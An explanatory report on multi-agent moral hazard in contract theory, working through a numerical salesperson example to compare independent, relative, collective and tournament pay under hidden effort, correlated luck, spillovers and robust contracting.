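# Incentive contracts for several agents with separate tasks and hidden effort

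## The hidden-effort problem with one agent and with several

Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies how parties write agreements when one side cannot see everything that matters to it. In one of its standard problems, a principal offers contracts to one or more agents, who do tasks for pay, and receives the benefit of their work. Agents find effort burdensome and the principal does not see it, so an agent on a flat wage has no financial reason to supply any. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

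A manufacturer sells machines through two salespeople in different cities, each with a sales target for the quarter. When the quarter ends, the manufacturer knows who met the target, but not how many customers each salesperson visited or whether one who missed it had worked hard in a bad market. A court couldn't verify the visits either, so the contracts have to depend on whether each salesperson met the target. The same model applies to effort outside sales. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) applies it to a lawyer with a client and a doctor with a patient.

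### One agent and the smallest bonus

The running example starts with a single agent, a salesperson. Working costs the agent c = 1. The task succeeds with probability p1 = 0.6 if the agent works and p0 = 0.2 if the agent shirks. The agent is risk-neutral, meaning that only average pay matters to them, and could earn nothing elsewhere. Payments cannot be negative, a rule called limited liability.

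Suppose the principal pays a bonus b for success and nothing for failure. An agent who works expects p1 b − c, and an agent who shirks expects p0 b. The agent is willing to work only if

p1 b − c ≥ p0 b.

This is the incentive constraint. Solving it for the bonus gives b ≥ c/(p1 − p0), so the smallest bonus that induces effort is 1/0.4 = 2.5. At 2.5 the agent is indifferent, and the usual convention is that an indifferent agent works. With any larger bonus, the agent strictly prefers to work. Paying for failure as well would hurt the principal, because it would narrow the difference in pay that motivates the agent.

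The principal therefore expects to pay 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 for effort that costs the agent 1. The difference of 0.5 is the agent's rent, or p0 c/(p1 − p0) in general. It equals what the agent could get by doing nothing. A salesperson who stays at home still hits the target one time in five and collects 2.5, worth 0.5 on average, so the principal must leave a working agent at least that well off. The rent rises with the probability that a shirking agent succeeds. If that probability were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the bonus would have to be 5 and the rent would be 2. If it were zero, there would be no rent.

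If the principal could observe effort, the contract would be trivial: the agent works and receives 1. The principal's outcome in that case is the first best, the benchmark for every contract that follows. When effort is hidden, the principal has to pay 1.5 instead, and this difference can also change what work gets done. Suppose a success is worth V to the principal. Effort raises the expected benefit by 0.4V, which exceeds its cost of 1 when V is above 2.5. But because the principal has to pay 1.5, she wants the effort only if V is above 3.75. For values in between, worthwhile work goes undone. Papers on several agents mostly set this decision aside by assuming that the principal wants everyone to work, and look for the cheapest contract that gets them to.

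### Where the cost comes from

The rent exists because the principal cannot fine the agent. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey built on a two-agent version of this model, gives the contract that would remove it. In the running example, it pays 2 for success and charges 0.5 for failure. A working agent then expects 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the cost of the effort, while a shirking agent expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0. The agent is willing to work and keeps no rent, and the principal reaches the first best. Both payments are 0.5 lower than in the contract without fines, so the gap between them is still 2.5.

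How far limited liability rules this out depends on what the agent owns. An agent who can put down a deposit of 0.2 and lose it if they fail keeps a rent of 0.3, and one who can risk 0.5 keeps no rent. Holmström describes a more drastic version, in which the agent leases the whole activity. If a success is worth 5, the salesperson pays a fee of 2 at the start and keeps all the proceeds. On average they break even if they work and lose 1 if they shirk, so they work. But a salesperson who works still misses the target in 40 percent of quarters and is then 2 out of pocket, a loss that many employees could not or would not accept.

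The other classical source of cost is risk aversion. A risk-averse agent dislikes uncertain pay and needs a higher average payment to accept it. Departing from the running example, suppose that the agent values a payment at its square root, that effort lowers satisfaction by one unit, and that another employer offers one unit of satisfaction. If the principal could observe effort, a flat wage of 4 would be enough, since the square root of 4 less the effort leaves 1. With hidden effort and the same success probabilities as before, the cheapest contract that induces effort pays 9 for success and 0.25 for failure, or 5.5 on average. The extra 1.5 compensates the agent for risk. Unlike the rent in the running example, it makes the agent no better off, since both the flat wage and the risky contract leave them with one unit of satisfaction on average after subtracting effort.

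Early work on moral hazard mostly assumed risk-averse agents. Some more recent work, including the model of Fleckinger and colleagues, assumes risk-neutral agents and limited liability because the algebra is simpler. The importance of this choice is easier to judge with several contracts to compare.

### Adding the second agent

The example now includes the salesperson in the other city again, with the same costs and the same chances of success. An agent's individual outcome is the success or failure of that agent's own task, so two agents produce four possible pairs of outcomes. A contract for one agent therefore lists four payments, one for each pair.

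| Own task | Other agent's task | Pay | Probability if both work | Probability if this agent shirks and the other works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | w(S,S) | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Succeeds | Fails | w(S,F) | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Fails | Succeeds | w(F,S) | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Fails | Fails | w(F,F) | 0.16 | 0.32 |

These probabilities assume that the two agents' luck is unrelated, which is not true if both cities share a business cycle. Correlation raises the chance that both agents succeed and the chance that both fail by gamma each. It lowers the chance of each mixed outcome, in which one agent succeeds and the other fails, by the same amount. In the running example, gamma is 0 unless stated otherwise.

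Under independent pay, an agent's payment depends only on their own outcome. The one-agent bonus, offered to each salesperson separately, is the obvious case:

| Independent pay | Other succeeds | Other fails |
|---|---|---|
| Own task succeeds | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Own task fails | 0 | 0 |

Relative pay is higher, for a given own outcome, when the other agent fails. A prize for the best salesperson of the month has this character. In its starkest form, the principal pays only an agent who succeeds alone:

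| Relative pay | Other succeeds | Other fails |
|---|---|---|
| Own task succeeds | 0 | 6.25 |
| Own task fails | 0 | 0 |

Collective pay is higher, for a given own outcome, when the other agent succeeds. Team bonuses and profit shares belong here. The starkest form pays only for joint success:

| Collective pay | Other succeeds | Other fails |
|---|---|---|
| Own task succeeds | 4.17 | 0 |
| Own task fails | 0 | 0 |

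The bonuses of 6.25 and 4.17 come from the same incentive constraint as before, with the added assumption that the other agent works. Shirking cuts an agent's chance of succeeding alone from 0.24 to 0.08, so the bonus for succeeding alone must be at least 1/0.16 = 6.25. It cuts the chance of joint success from 0.36 to 0.12, so the bonus for joint success must be at least 1/0.24, or about 4.17. All of these contracts cost the principal 1.5 per agent and leave each agent a rent of 0.5. There are also mixed contracts, such as one in which an agent who succeeds earns more if the other also succeeds, and an agent who fails earns more if the other also fails.

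The contracts tie in cost only when tasks are unrelated and agents are risk-neutral. A risk-averse salesperson whose pay depended on the luck of a stranger in another city would demand compensation for the risk, and the principal would get no extra effort in return, so independent pay would cost less. When the other agent's result is informative, risk aversion and limited liability normally favour the same kind of contract. Fleckinger and colleagues explain that both frictions restrict how far payments can vary, so the principal concentrates pay on the outcomes where each dollar motivates most. They measure this by incentive efficiency, which for a given pair of outcomes is the fall in its probability if the agent shirks, divided by its probability if everyone works. The principal pays risk-neutral agents only at the pair with the highest incentive efficiency. If agents are risk-averse, the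 contract is less extreme, because pay varies across all four pairs and rises with incentive efficiency.

### What each agent expects of the other

With one agent, the principal only had to make working at least as good for the agent as shirking. When there are two agents, the better choice for one can depend on what the other does. The next table gives an agent's expected pay minus the cost of their own effort under each of the contracts above.

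| Contract | Agent's choice | Other works | Other shirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Work | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Independent | Shirk | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Relative | Work | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Relative | Shirk | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collective | Work | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Collective | Shirk | 0.50 | 0.17 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only their own choice. Under the collective contract, both agents working is an equilibrium, because an agent who switches to shirking still expects 0.50. Both shirking is also an equilibrium, because an agent who starts working while the other shirks lowers their own expected payoff from 0.17 to −0.50. A contract achieves partial implementation if everyone working is one equilibrium, possibly among several. It achieves unique implementation, which some authors call full implementation, if everyone working is the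 only equilibrium.

Adding a cent to the independent bonus makes working strictly better whether the other agent works or shirks, so independent pay achieves unique implementation at almost no extra cost. The same addition works for relative pay, though the agents would be better off if both shirked, since each would then expect 1.00 instead of about 0.50. A small addition is not enough for collective pay. When the other agent shirks, working raises the chance of joint success only from 0.04 to 0.12, which at a bonus of 4.17 is worth 0.33, less than the effort cost of 1.

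How seriously to take the bad equilibrium is a matter of judgement. Both agents prefer the equilibrium in which they work, which might lead them to it. At the smallest collective bonus, however, that equilibrium is fragile. Fleckinger and colleagues point out that if an agent thinks there is even a slight chance that the other will shirk, shirking becomes the better reply. Most authors in the field avoid the difficulty by letting the principal pick the equilibrium it prefers. *Luce contracts* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2024) does the same. It studies agents with separate tasks who choose their own probability of success, and gives an example of a bonus payable only if everybody succeeds, in which everyone succeeding for certain and everyone failing for certain are both equilibria.

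### What the principal can observe

So far the manufacturer has known which salesperson hit the target. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2023) analyses this case for any number of agents. Each agent's action affects only that agent's outcome, and the principal sees every outcome separately. If each agent's pay depends only on their own result, no agent's earnings depend on what the others do, so there is no question of which equilibrium they will settle on. This holds even when the principal's benefit depends on the results jointly, as when a second sale is worth less to the manufacturer than the first because the factory is near capacity. Such a link affects whose effort is worth paying for, but it does not by itself give the principal a reason to tie one agent's pay to another's result.

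In other settings the principal sees only one joint result. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) poses the problem of paying team members when nobody can observe the others' effort and only total output is visible. Movers carrying a piano are one example, and the two salespeople are another if the manufacturer's books record only total sales. The principal then cannot tell whether the first agent succeeded and the second failed or the reverse, so w(S,F) and w(F,S) must be equal. This rules out the independent and relative contracts above, which both pay the successful agent and not the other.

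The manufacturer can still use the collective contract, because the total reveals when both agents succeed. The contract still costs 1.5 per agent and has an equilibrium in which both shirk. The manufacturer could instead pay each agent a commission of 2.5 on every success, whoever achieved it. An agent's own effort then adds 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 to their expected pay regardless of what the other does, so raising the commission by a cent makes working the only equilibrium. But each agent is also paid for the other's successes, so expected pay per agent doubles to 3 and the rent rises from 0.5 to 2.

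Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that firms exist partly because team output is not a sum of separate contributions, which tempts members to free-ride, that is, to shirk in the expectation that others' work will produce the shared reward. They proposed a monitor as the remedy. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analyzed the one-agent problem under risk aversion and proved that an additional signal can improve a contract exactly when it carries information about effort that the outcome alone does not. Another agent's result can be such a signal. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, identified free-riding and competition as the features that many-agent problems add to the one-agent model, and concluded that competition is useful only as a way to extract information. Mookherjee (1984), in *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents*, derived the conditions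 under which independent contracts are optimal and discussed the problem with assuming that agents will play the equilibrium the principal intends.

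## When one agent's pay should depend on another's result

Independent, relative and collective pay all cost the manufacturer 1.5 per salesperson when the salespeople are risk-neutral and their tasks are unrelated. The costs differ once one salesperson's result depends on the other's luck or effort. The manufacturer can then use a single ratio to find the cheapest contract.

### The best outcome to pay for

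Write q1(R) for the probability of an outcome pair R when both agents work, and q0(R) for its probability when this agent shirks and the other works. Suppose the principal promises the agent one more dollar if R occurs. The promise costs her q1(R) on average, since she expects both agents to work. It also widens the gap between the agent's expected pay from working and from shirking by q1(R) − q0(R). Incentive efficiency is the second amount divided by the first:

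I(R) = (q1(R) − q0(R)) / q1(R) = 1 − q0(R)/q1(R).

I(R) is the incentive that each dollar of expected pay at R provides. The principal needs c units of incentive in total, so she minimizes expected pay by paying only where I(R) is highest. Her expected payment per agent is then c divided by the highest I(R), and anything above c is rent. I(R) cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only at a pair that never occurs when the agent shirks. If the principal can pay at such a pair, she leaves no rent.

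Fleckinger and colleagues prove the rule with Lagrange multipliers. The principal chooses non-negative payments w(R) to minimise the sum of q1(R)w(R), subject to the incentive constraint that the sum of (q1(R) − q0(R))w(R) is at least c. Let λ be the multiplier on the incentive constraint and μ(R) ≥ 0 the multiplier on the condition that w(R) is not negative. The first-order condition for each payment is

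−q1(R) + λ(q1(R) − q0(R)) + μ(R) = 0.

Dividing by q1(R) and rearranging gives I(R) = (1/λ)(1 − μ(R)/q1(R)). Wherever the principal pays something, μ(R) is zero, so I(R) equals 1/λ. Everywhere else I(R) is at most 1/λ, so she pays only at pairs with the highest incentive efficiency. The multiplier λ is the price of incentives. In the running example it is 1.5, so if effort cost the agent 0.1 more, the principal would pay 0.15 more.

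When the tasks are unrelated, the probability of a pair of results is the agent's own probability times the other agent's. The other agent's probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator of I(R), so it cancels. Incentive efficiency is then 2/3 whenever the agent succeeds and −1 whenever the agent fails, regardless of the other agent's result. Joint success and success alone therefore tie, and the principal can divide her payments between them however she likes.

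### Correlated luck

Salespeople in two cities that share a business cycle tend to have good quarters together. This correlation, gamma, shifts the probability of each pair of results by the same amount whether the agent works or shirks, so the bonuses stay at 4.17 for joint success and 6.25 for succeeding alone. The correlation changes only how often the principal pays them.

With gamma = 0.04 (a correlation coefficient of about 0.17), a working agent succeeds alone with probability 0.20 instead of 0.24. The bonus of 6.25 for succeeding alone now costs 1.25 on average and leaves the agent a rent of 0.25, half the rent under independent pay. The bonus for joint success costs 1.67 on average, because the principal now pays it in 40 percent of quarters. When both salespeople hit their targets, a good economy may be the reason. That explanation is less likely when one succeeds while a hard-working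 colleague fails. An agent who works is five times as likely to succeed alone as one who shirks (0.20 against 0.04), but joint success is only two and a half times as likely (0.40 against 0.16).

Luck can also run in opposite directions, as when one salesperson sells umbrellas and the other sells sun cream. With gamma = −0.04, joint success is four times as likely if the agent works as if he doesn't, because no single kind of weather helps both salespeople. The bonus of 4.17 then costs 1.33 on average and leaves a rent of 0.33. The next table gives the rent per agent in each case.

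| Gamma | Independent pay | Relative pay | Collective pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The rent is (0.08 − gamma)/0.16 under relative pay and (0.12 + gamma)/0.24 under collective pay. In this example, gamma can be at most 0.08, where a shirking agent never succeeds alone and the rent under relative pay is zero. Gamma cannot fall below −0.04, because two shirking agents with unrelated luck would both succeed only 4 percent of the time, and a lower gamma would make that probability negative.

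In the table, a manufacturer who chooses relative pay but has the sign of gamma wrong leaves a rent of 0.75, while independent pay leaves 0.50 whatever gamma is. Because the rents are linear in gamma, a risk-neutral principal who is unsure of its value needs only her average estimate to choose between the schemes. Regulators similarly rely on positive correlation. Fleckinger and colleagues give the example of Ofwat, the water regulator in England and Wales, which uses statistical comparisons between companies to set their price caps.

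The same rule holds when the two agents work for rival firms. *Designing Managerial Incentives in Competitive Markets* (Ivars, 2026) models two firms, each with a manager whose pay can depend on both managers' results. The sign of the correlation alone determines the form of the cheapest contract. Competition in the product market affects whether a firm's extra profit from effort covers the cost of inducing it. Ivars also finds that a more productive rival makes relative pay cheaper, because outperforming such a rival is stronger evidence of effort. In the running example with gamma = 0.04, raising the other agent's probability of success from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the cost of relative pay from 1.25 to 1.17.

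This assumes that gamma is the same whether or not the agent works. Suppose a boom helps only salespeople who are out visiting customers, so that gamma is 0.04 when both work and 0 when one shirks. Both agents then succeed with probability 0.40 if the agent works and 0.12 if he shirks, for an incentive efficiency of 0.7. The agent succeeds alone with probability 0.20 if he works and 0.08 if he shirks, for an efficiency of 0.6. Collective pay is now cheaper even though the agents' luck is positively correlated. With risk-averse agents, the same probabilities give a mixed contract, in which pay is collective after a success and relative after a failure. Ivars, citing earlier work by Fleckinger, notes that mixed contracts become more common when correlation depends on effort.

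### Spillovers

One agent's effort can also change the other's chance of success. If two retailers sell products that go together, one retailer's promotion brings customers to the other. If they sell the same product, the promotion takes customers away from the other. Fleckinger and colleagues call efforts complements when one agent's effort raises the other's chance of success, and substitutes when it lowers that chance. They show that, if the agents' luck is unrelated, pay should be collective when efforts are complements and relative when they are substitutes.

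Suppose the other agent's chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.5 if this agent shirks. Shirking then cuts the chance of joint success from 0.36 to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so a bonus of 1/0.26, or 3.85, for joint success is enough to induce effort. The bonus costs the principal 1.385 on average and leaves the agent a rent of 0.385. Rewarding the agent for succeeding alone works less well, because shirking raises the other agent's chance of failure from 0.4 to 0.5. That bonus would have to be 7.14 and would cost 1.71 on average.

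Suppose instead that the agents' efforts are substitutes, so the other agent's chance of success rises from 0.6 to 0.7 if this agent shirks. Shirking then lowers the chance that only this agent succeeds from 0.24 to 0.06. A bonus of 5.56 for that outcome costs 1.33 on average, while a bonus for joint success would cost 1.64.

Complementary efforts and positively correlated luck often occur together, as with two salespeople who pass each other leads in the same market, but they favor opposite kinds of contract. In the example with complements, the two effects cancel at gamma = 0.03, where joint success and succeeding alone both have an incentive efficiency of 2/3 and independent pay is again as cheap as any other contract. If gamma is higher, relative pay is cheapest despite the spillover.

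### Another agent's result as a signal

Both cases follow from the 1979 result on additional signals, which Holmström calls the informativeness principle and credits to Steven Shavell as well as himself. Formally, a signal y adds nothing to an outcome x when the joint probability of x and y, given effort e, splits into two factors:

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) h(y | x).

The second factor does not contain e, so once the principal knows x, the chance of each value of y is the same whether or not the agent worked.

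In the running example, x is the agent's own result and y is the other agent's. When the tasks are unrelated, the other agent succeeds in 60 percent of the quarters in which this agent succeeds, whether this agent worked or shirked. With gamma = 0.04, that share is 67 percent if this agent worked and 80 percent if they shirked, so the other's success is evidence of shirking. With the complements above, it is 60 percent if they worked and 50 percent if they shirked, so the other's success is evidence of work. Holmström describes two ways a signal can be informative. It can respond directly to effort, as the other agent's result does when there are spillovers, or it can reveal something about the luck that affected the outcome.

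The principle implies that noise alone never makes a signal worthless, and neither does the agent's lack of control over it. Accountants have a rule that pay should depend only on what an employee can control, and relative pay appears to break it. Holmström answers that the agent's own result already depends on outside factors, so a comparison that filters them out gives a better measure of what the agent did. The principle also implies that a contract should not use a signal that adds no information. For example, if precautions affect whether an accident happens but not how bad it is, an insurance policy should impose a deductible and cover all damage beyond it, because the size of the loss gives no further evidence of care.

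In these models, the principal designs the contract so that the agent works, and she knows that it succeeds. The best contract nevertheless pays the agent as if she were inferring effort from the results. With several agents, the signal about one agent depends on another agent's choice, so it is reliable only as long as that other agent behaves as the principal expects.

Holmström's original proof also used the first-order approach, which replaces the agent's full choice of effort with a first-order condition and is not always valid. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018) extends the analysis to settings where this approach may fail.

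In practice, an informative comparison can still do harm in ways the model leaves out. In Holmström's example, removing the whole effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would filter out luck but also distort their investment decisions, which should respond to those prices. Comparing colleagues who work together can damage cooperation or lead them to collude.

### The ranking under risk aversion

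In Holmström's lecture, the best contract for a risk-averse agent with two effort levels satisfies

1/u′(w(R)) = λ + μ(1 − q0(R)/q1(R)),

where u′ is the agent's marginal utility of money, λ is now the multiplier on the agent's willingness to take the job and μ the multiplier on the incentive constraint. The expression in brackets is I(R). Since 1/u′ rises with pay, the outcome pairs rank by pay exactly as they rank by incentive efficiency.

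The earlier example of an agent who values a payment at its square root shows the size of the effect. Correlated luck changes the cheapest contract as follows:

| Own result, other's result | Gamma = −0.04 | Gamma = 0 | Gamma = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 9.52 | 9.00 | 8.25 |
| Success, failure | 8.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Failure, success | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Failure, failure | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
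| Average payment | 5.45 | 5.50 | 5.45 |

Pay is still relative when the agents' results are positively correlated and collective when they are negatively correlated, now after failure as well as after success. Under relative pay, an agent who fails earns less if the other succeeds, because a bad quarter then can't explain the failure. But most of an agent's pay still depends on their own result, and the principal saves only 0.05 by using the other's, compared with 0.25 for risk-neutral agents at gamma = 0.04. The contracts in which an agent earns nothing unless the other fails, or nothing unless the other succeeds, result from assuming risk neutrality, so they are a poor guide to how much of a risk-averse employee's pay should depend on colleagues' results.

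### Many agents

With more than two agents, a spillover can spread, as one agent's effort encourages a second, whose effort encourages a third. *Moral Hazard with Network Effects* (Claveria Mayol, 2024) studies risk-averse agents who each produce a separate output and find effort more rewarding when the people they are linked to work hard. Each agent is paid a fixed amount plus a share of their own output. Although the efforts are complements, tying one agent's pay to another's output would only expose the agent to more risk. The links affect how agents feel about working, and the noise in each output is independent, so for given efforts a colleague's output contains no evidence about the agent. A spillover justifies linking pay only if one agent's effort directly affects another's output.

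The network does change how strongly the principal motivates each agent. In an example with three agents, the middle one influences the other two, and the cost of effort, the noise and the risk aversion are such that an isolated agent would receive half of each extra unit of output. The outer agents still receive half. The middle agent's share rises to 0.73 when the peer effect has strength 0.2, and to 1.33 when it has strength 0.5. At 1.33, the principal pays the middle agent more for an extra unit than the unit is worth, because the others' additional effort makes up the difference.

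Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, study the case in which the principal sees only the outcome of a shared project. Everyone's incentive pay must then depend on that outcome, and the principal has to decide how to divide it. If she raises one member's bonus, that member works harder, people whose efforts complement theirs do too, and people whose efforts are substitutes have a reason to work less. Under the optimal contract, the product of three quantities is the same for everyone who receives incentive pay: the agent's direct effect on the team's performance, the agent's centrality, and how strongly the agent responds to money. Centrality measures how much the agent's effort changes the incentives of other productive members, directly and through chains of others. If the product were higher for one agent than for another, the principal could gain by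 shifting some of the bonus from the agent with the lower product to the one with the higher.

As complementarities grow stronger, pay shifts from agents who would produce most on their own to those who make others more productive. In one numerical example, a principal who ignores large spillovers misses most of the available profit. But strengthening the links between agents can lower an agent's centrality and pay, because the principal adjusts everybody's contract. Complementarity across the whole team, rather than between pairs, makes pay more equal, while highly substitutable efforts justify concentrating pay on the most productive members.

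### When the principal does not know every action

So far the principal has known how often a shirking agent succeeds. In the running example, a shirking salesperson succeeds 20 percent of the time, and a bonus of 2.5 is just enough to deter shirking. Suppose a salesperson discovers an effortless routine that succeeds 30 percent of the time. Working now adds only 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 to expected pay compared with the routine, which is less than the cost of effort, so the salesperson switches to the routine.

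In *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, Kambhampati (2024) studies a principal who knows only some of the actions open to the agents and judges a contract by her worst-case profit. He builds on Gabriel Carroll's 2015 model of a single agent. The principal knows that the agents' luck is unrelated and that no agent can affect another's result. In the standard theory, linking one agent's pay to another's result has no benefit under these conditions.

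Suppose a success is worth 15 to the principal, and consider one agent with an independent bonus b. The agent prefers an effortless routine with success probability p to working if pb > 0.6b − 1, or p > 0.6 − 1/b. The agent does not choose routines below this threshold, so the worst case for the principal is a routine just above it, which gives her (0.6 − 1/b)(15 − b). A bonus of 2.5 guarantees her 2.5. The best independent bonus is 5, which raises the threshold to 0.4 and guarantees her 4.

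Now suppose the principal pays 3.5 to an agent who succeeds alone and 6 to an agent who succeeds together with the other. As long as the other agent works, a success still earns 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 6 = 5 on average, so each agent has the same incentive to work as before. If both agents instead use a routine that takes no effort and succeeds with probability 0.4, a success earns only 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.5 on average. Collective pay therefore lowers the principal's wage bill in the worst case and raises her worst-case profit per agent from 4 to 0.4 × 10.5 = 4.2.

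This contract protects her against a single new routine, but the agents might have several. Once one agent has become less productive, a success is worth less to the other, and an even worse routine becomes attractive. Under the contract above, the two could settle at a success probability of about 0.375 each, where profit per agent is 3.96. Kambhampati's proof avoids this with a more generous contract, such as one that pays 4 for succeeding alone and 6.5 for joint success. Even an agent who is sure that the other will fail earns 4 for a success, and so rejects any routine with a success probability below 0.35. Since each agent can count on at least that probability from the other, a success is worth at least 4.875 on average, which raises the threshold to 0.395. Repeating the argument brings it to 0.4, so the principal again makes 4 in the worst equilibrium. She makes strictly more in the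 best equilibrium, because agents who start out working face a reward of 5.5 for success and give up less productivity for each unit of effort they save.

The result, which Kambhampati calls an anti-informativeness principle, holds for any number of agents and many levels of output. For two agents who have the same possible actions and can each either succeed or fail, he proves that every optimal symmetric contract is collective. No relative contract beats the best independent one. The reverse of the previous example shows why. If the principal pays 6.5 for succeeding alone and 4 for joint success, the average payment per success rises when both agents put in less effort.

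He offers the theory as one possible explanation for a puzzle in earlier data. Of 3,795 salespeople at one company who worked alone, 3,287 had contracts that rewarded group sales as well as their own. Peer pressure could also explain these contracts, and he does not claim that the company's exact formula is optimal.

The argument requires the principal to plan for the worst case. If she attached probabilities to the possible routines, the benefit of collective pay would depend on how likely both agents were to slacken together. Kambhampati also rules out contracts under which agents report which actions they have and nobody is paid if the reports disagree. In theory such a contract could restore the standard solution, but it would defeat the purpose of finding one contract that works in many circumstances. Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, show that a principal who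 draws the agent's share of output at random can guarantee herself more than with any fixed contract. With the numbers used here, their formula raises the one-agent guarantee from 4 to about 5.1. The worst-case routine must be settled before the draw, however, because randomising gains her nothing if agents' options can depend on the result.

*Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) drops the assumption that agents cannot affect one another's results. The principal regards any game that contains the known actions as possible, including one in which agents harm each other. Independent pay then loses its guarantee as well. Suppose each salesperson can raid the other's customers without effort. If only one raids, the raider always succeeds and the victim always fails, but if both raid, each succeeds only one time in twenty. Under an independent bonus of 2.5, each does better by raiding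 whatever the other does, so both raid and the manufacturer ends up with almost no sales.

Dai and Toikka prove that a contract can guarantee the principal more profit than paying nothing only if it aligns the agents' interests, meaning that no two agents ever disagree about which of two distributions of results is better. Among such contracts, a linear one, which gives each agent a fixed share of the value the team produces, guarantees the most profit. One example pays each agent a commission on every sale, whoever makes it. Under this contract, an agent who sees the other raiding does better to stay idle, because the team then makes one sale instead of almost none.

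Sharing the output weakens each agent's incentive, so it works only if the project is productive enough. For example, suppose two partners can each work at a cost of 1 or do nothing, and the project yields nothing unless both work. A partner with a half share weighs the full cost of effort against half of the proceeds, as if effort cost 2. Profit-sharing therefore guarantees a positive surplus only if the expected output is worth more than 4, although the effort costs 2 in total.

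In both models, collective pay is better when the principal does not know every action available to the agents, but its best form depends on what she knows about interference between them. Kambhampati shows that contracts linear in team output are suboptimal when she is certain that the agents cannot affect one another. An earlier version of his paper, *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024), notes that existing arguments for linear contracts rely on an agent's ability to influence others' performance directly. For salespeople in distant cities, Kambhampati's assumption is plausible and independent pay is at worst a little too expensive. If they share customers, the manufacturer has to consider that one salesperson may take another's customers.

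Independent bonuses can be better than joint ones when the principal faces a different kind of uncertainty. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, assumes that the parties know the average result of each level of effort but not the full distribution of results. Pay is affine if it consists of a fixed amount plus a constant rate for each measured result. If any agent's pay is not affine, zero effort is the only equilibrium that is robust to this uncertainty. An independent bonus for success is affine. A bonus for joint success is not, because its expected value also depends on gamma. For example, two agents who each succeed in 60 percent of quarters could both succeed in as few as 20 percent of quarters or as many as 60 percent.

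## Tournaments and the limits of the principal's promises

So far in this report, relative pay has meant a bonus for an agent who succeeds while the other fails. Employers more often promise a fixed prize, such as a promotion, to whoever does best, which economists call a tournament. With two agents, the principal pays a prize W to the one with the better result. If both succeed or both fail, she tosses a coin to decide who gets it.

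If both agents work, each wins with probability 0.5. An agent who shirks while the other works succeeds alone with probability 0.08 and ties with probability 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44, so the chance of winning is 0.08 + 0.22 = 0.30. In general, shirking lowers an agent's chance of winning by (p1 − p0)/2. The smallest prize that induces effort therefore satisfies

W(p1 − p0)/2 = c, or W = 2c/(p1 − p0).

In the running example the prize is 5. Each agent expects to receive 2.5 and keeps a rent of 1.5, compared with 0.5 under independent pay.

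Correlated luck has no effect on the prize. An agent succeeds alone less often but wins half of the extra ties, so the changes in the agent's chance of winning add up to −gamma + gamma/2 + gamma/2 = 0. The principal can set the prize without knowing gamma, but the independent bonus of 2.5 doesn't require knowing gamma either.

The tournament is expensive because the principal pays the prize even when both agents fail. If she kept the money in that case, shirking would cut an agent's chance of winning from 0.42 to 0.14. A prize of 1/0.28 = 3.57 would then be enough to induce effort. This would cost her 1.5 per agent, the same as independent pay, so a tournament in which somebody always wins needs some other justification.

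### Ranking agents without measuring them

Some results are easier to rank than to measure. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, contrast salespeople, whose output an employer can count, with executives, whose effect on profits would be very costly to measure for every candidate for the top job. A board can still judge which vice-president has done best. The winner's salary may triple on the day of the promotion, even though the winner's skills have not tripled. The prospect of that salary gives people in junior positions a reason to work.

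Fleckinger and colleagues derive a condition under which poor measurement makes a tournament cheaper than independent pay. In their model, the principal always recognizes when one agent has succeeded and the other has failed. When both fail, however, she records two successes with probability β. This doesn't matter in a tournament, where she tosses a coin after any tie. Under independent pay, she ends up paying bonuses for some failures. The bonus also has to be larger, because an agent who shirks and fails may collect it anyway. The tournament is cheaper if

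β/(1 − β) > (1 − p1)/((1 − p1)² + gamma).

With gamma = 0, the right-hand side is 0.4/0.16 = 2.5 in the running example, so β has to exceed 0.71, which means the manufacturer would have to mistake two failures for two successes more than 71 percent of the time. If she did so half the time, the rent under independent pay would be 1.13, still below the tournament's 1.5. Positive correlation makes joint failures more common and lowers the threshold a little, to 0.67 at gamma = 0.04.

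Even above the threshold, the tournament isn't the cheapest contract. The principal never misreads the result when one agent succeeds alone, so a bonus of 6.25 for that outcome costs her 1.5 per agent on average, whatever β is. Misreading results favors relative pay, but it doesn't explain why she would award a prize after every tie.

### Shared shocks

Early research on tournaments paid more attention to shocks that affect every agent, such as a regional recession. If each agent's output is the sum of their effort, their own luck and the common shock, the shock cannot change who produces most.

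Whether this helps depends on the agents' attitude to risk. Lazear and Rosen prove that when workers are risk-neutral, a tournament leads to the same efficient effort as a piece rate, which pays a fixed amount per unit of output. Workers respond to the gap between the winner's and the loser's prize. The gap has to be wider when individual luck varies more, because a little extra effort is then less likely to decide the contest. Lazear and Rosen compare the tournament to a gamble in which each worker puts up an entrance fee and the winner takes both fees. Agents without money cannot pay such a fee. To remove the rent in the running example, the manufacturer would have to charge each salesperson an entrance fee of 1.5, three times the fine needed under independent pay.

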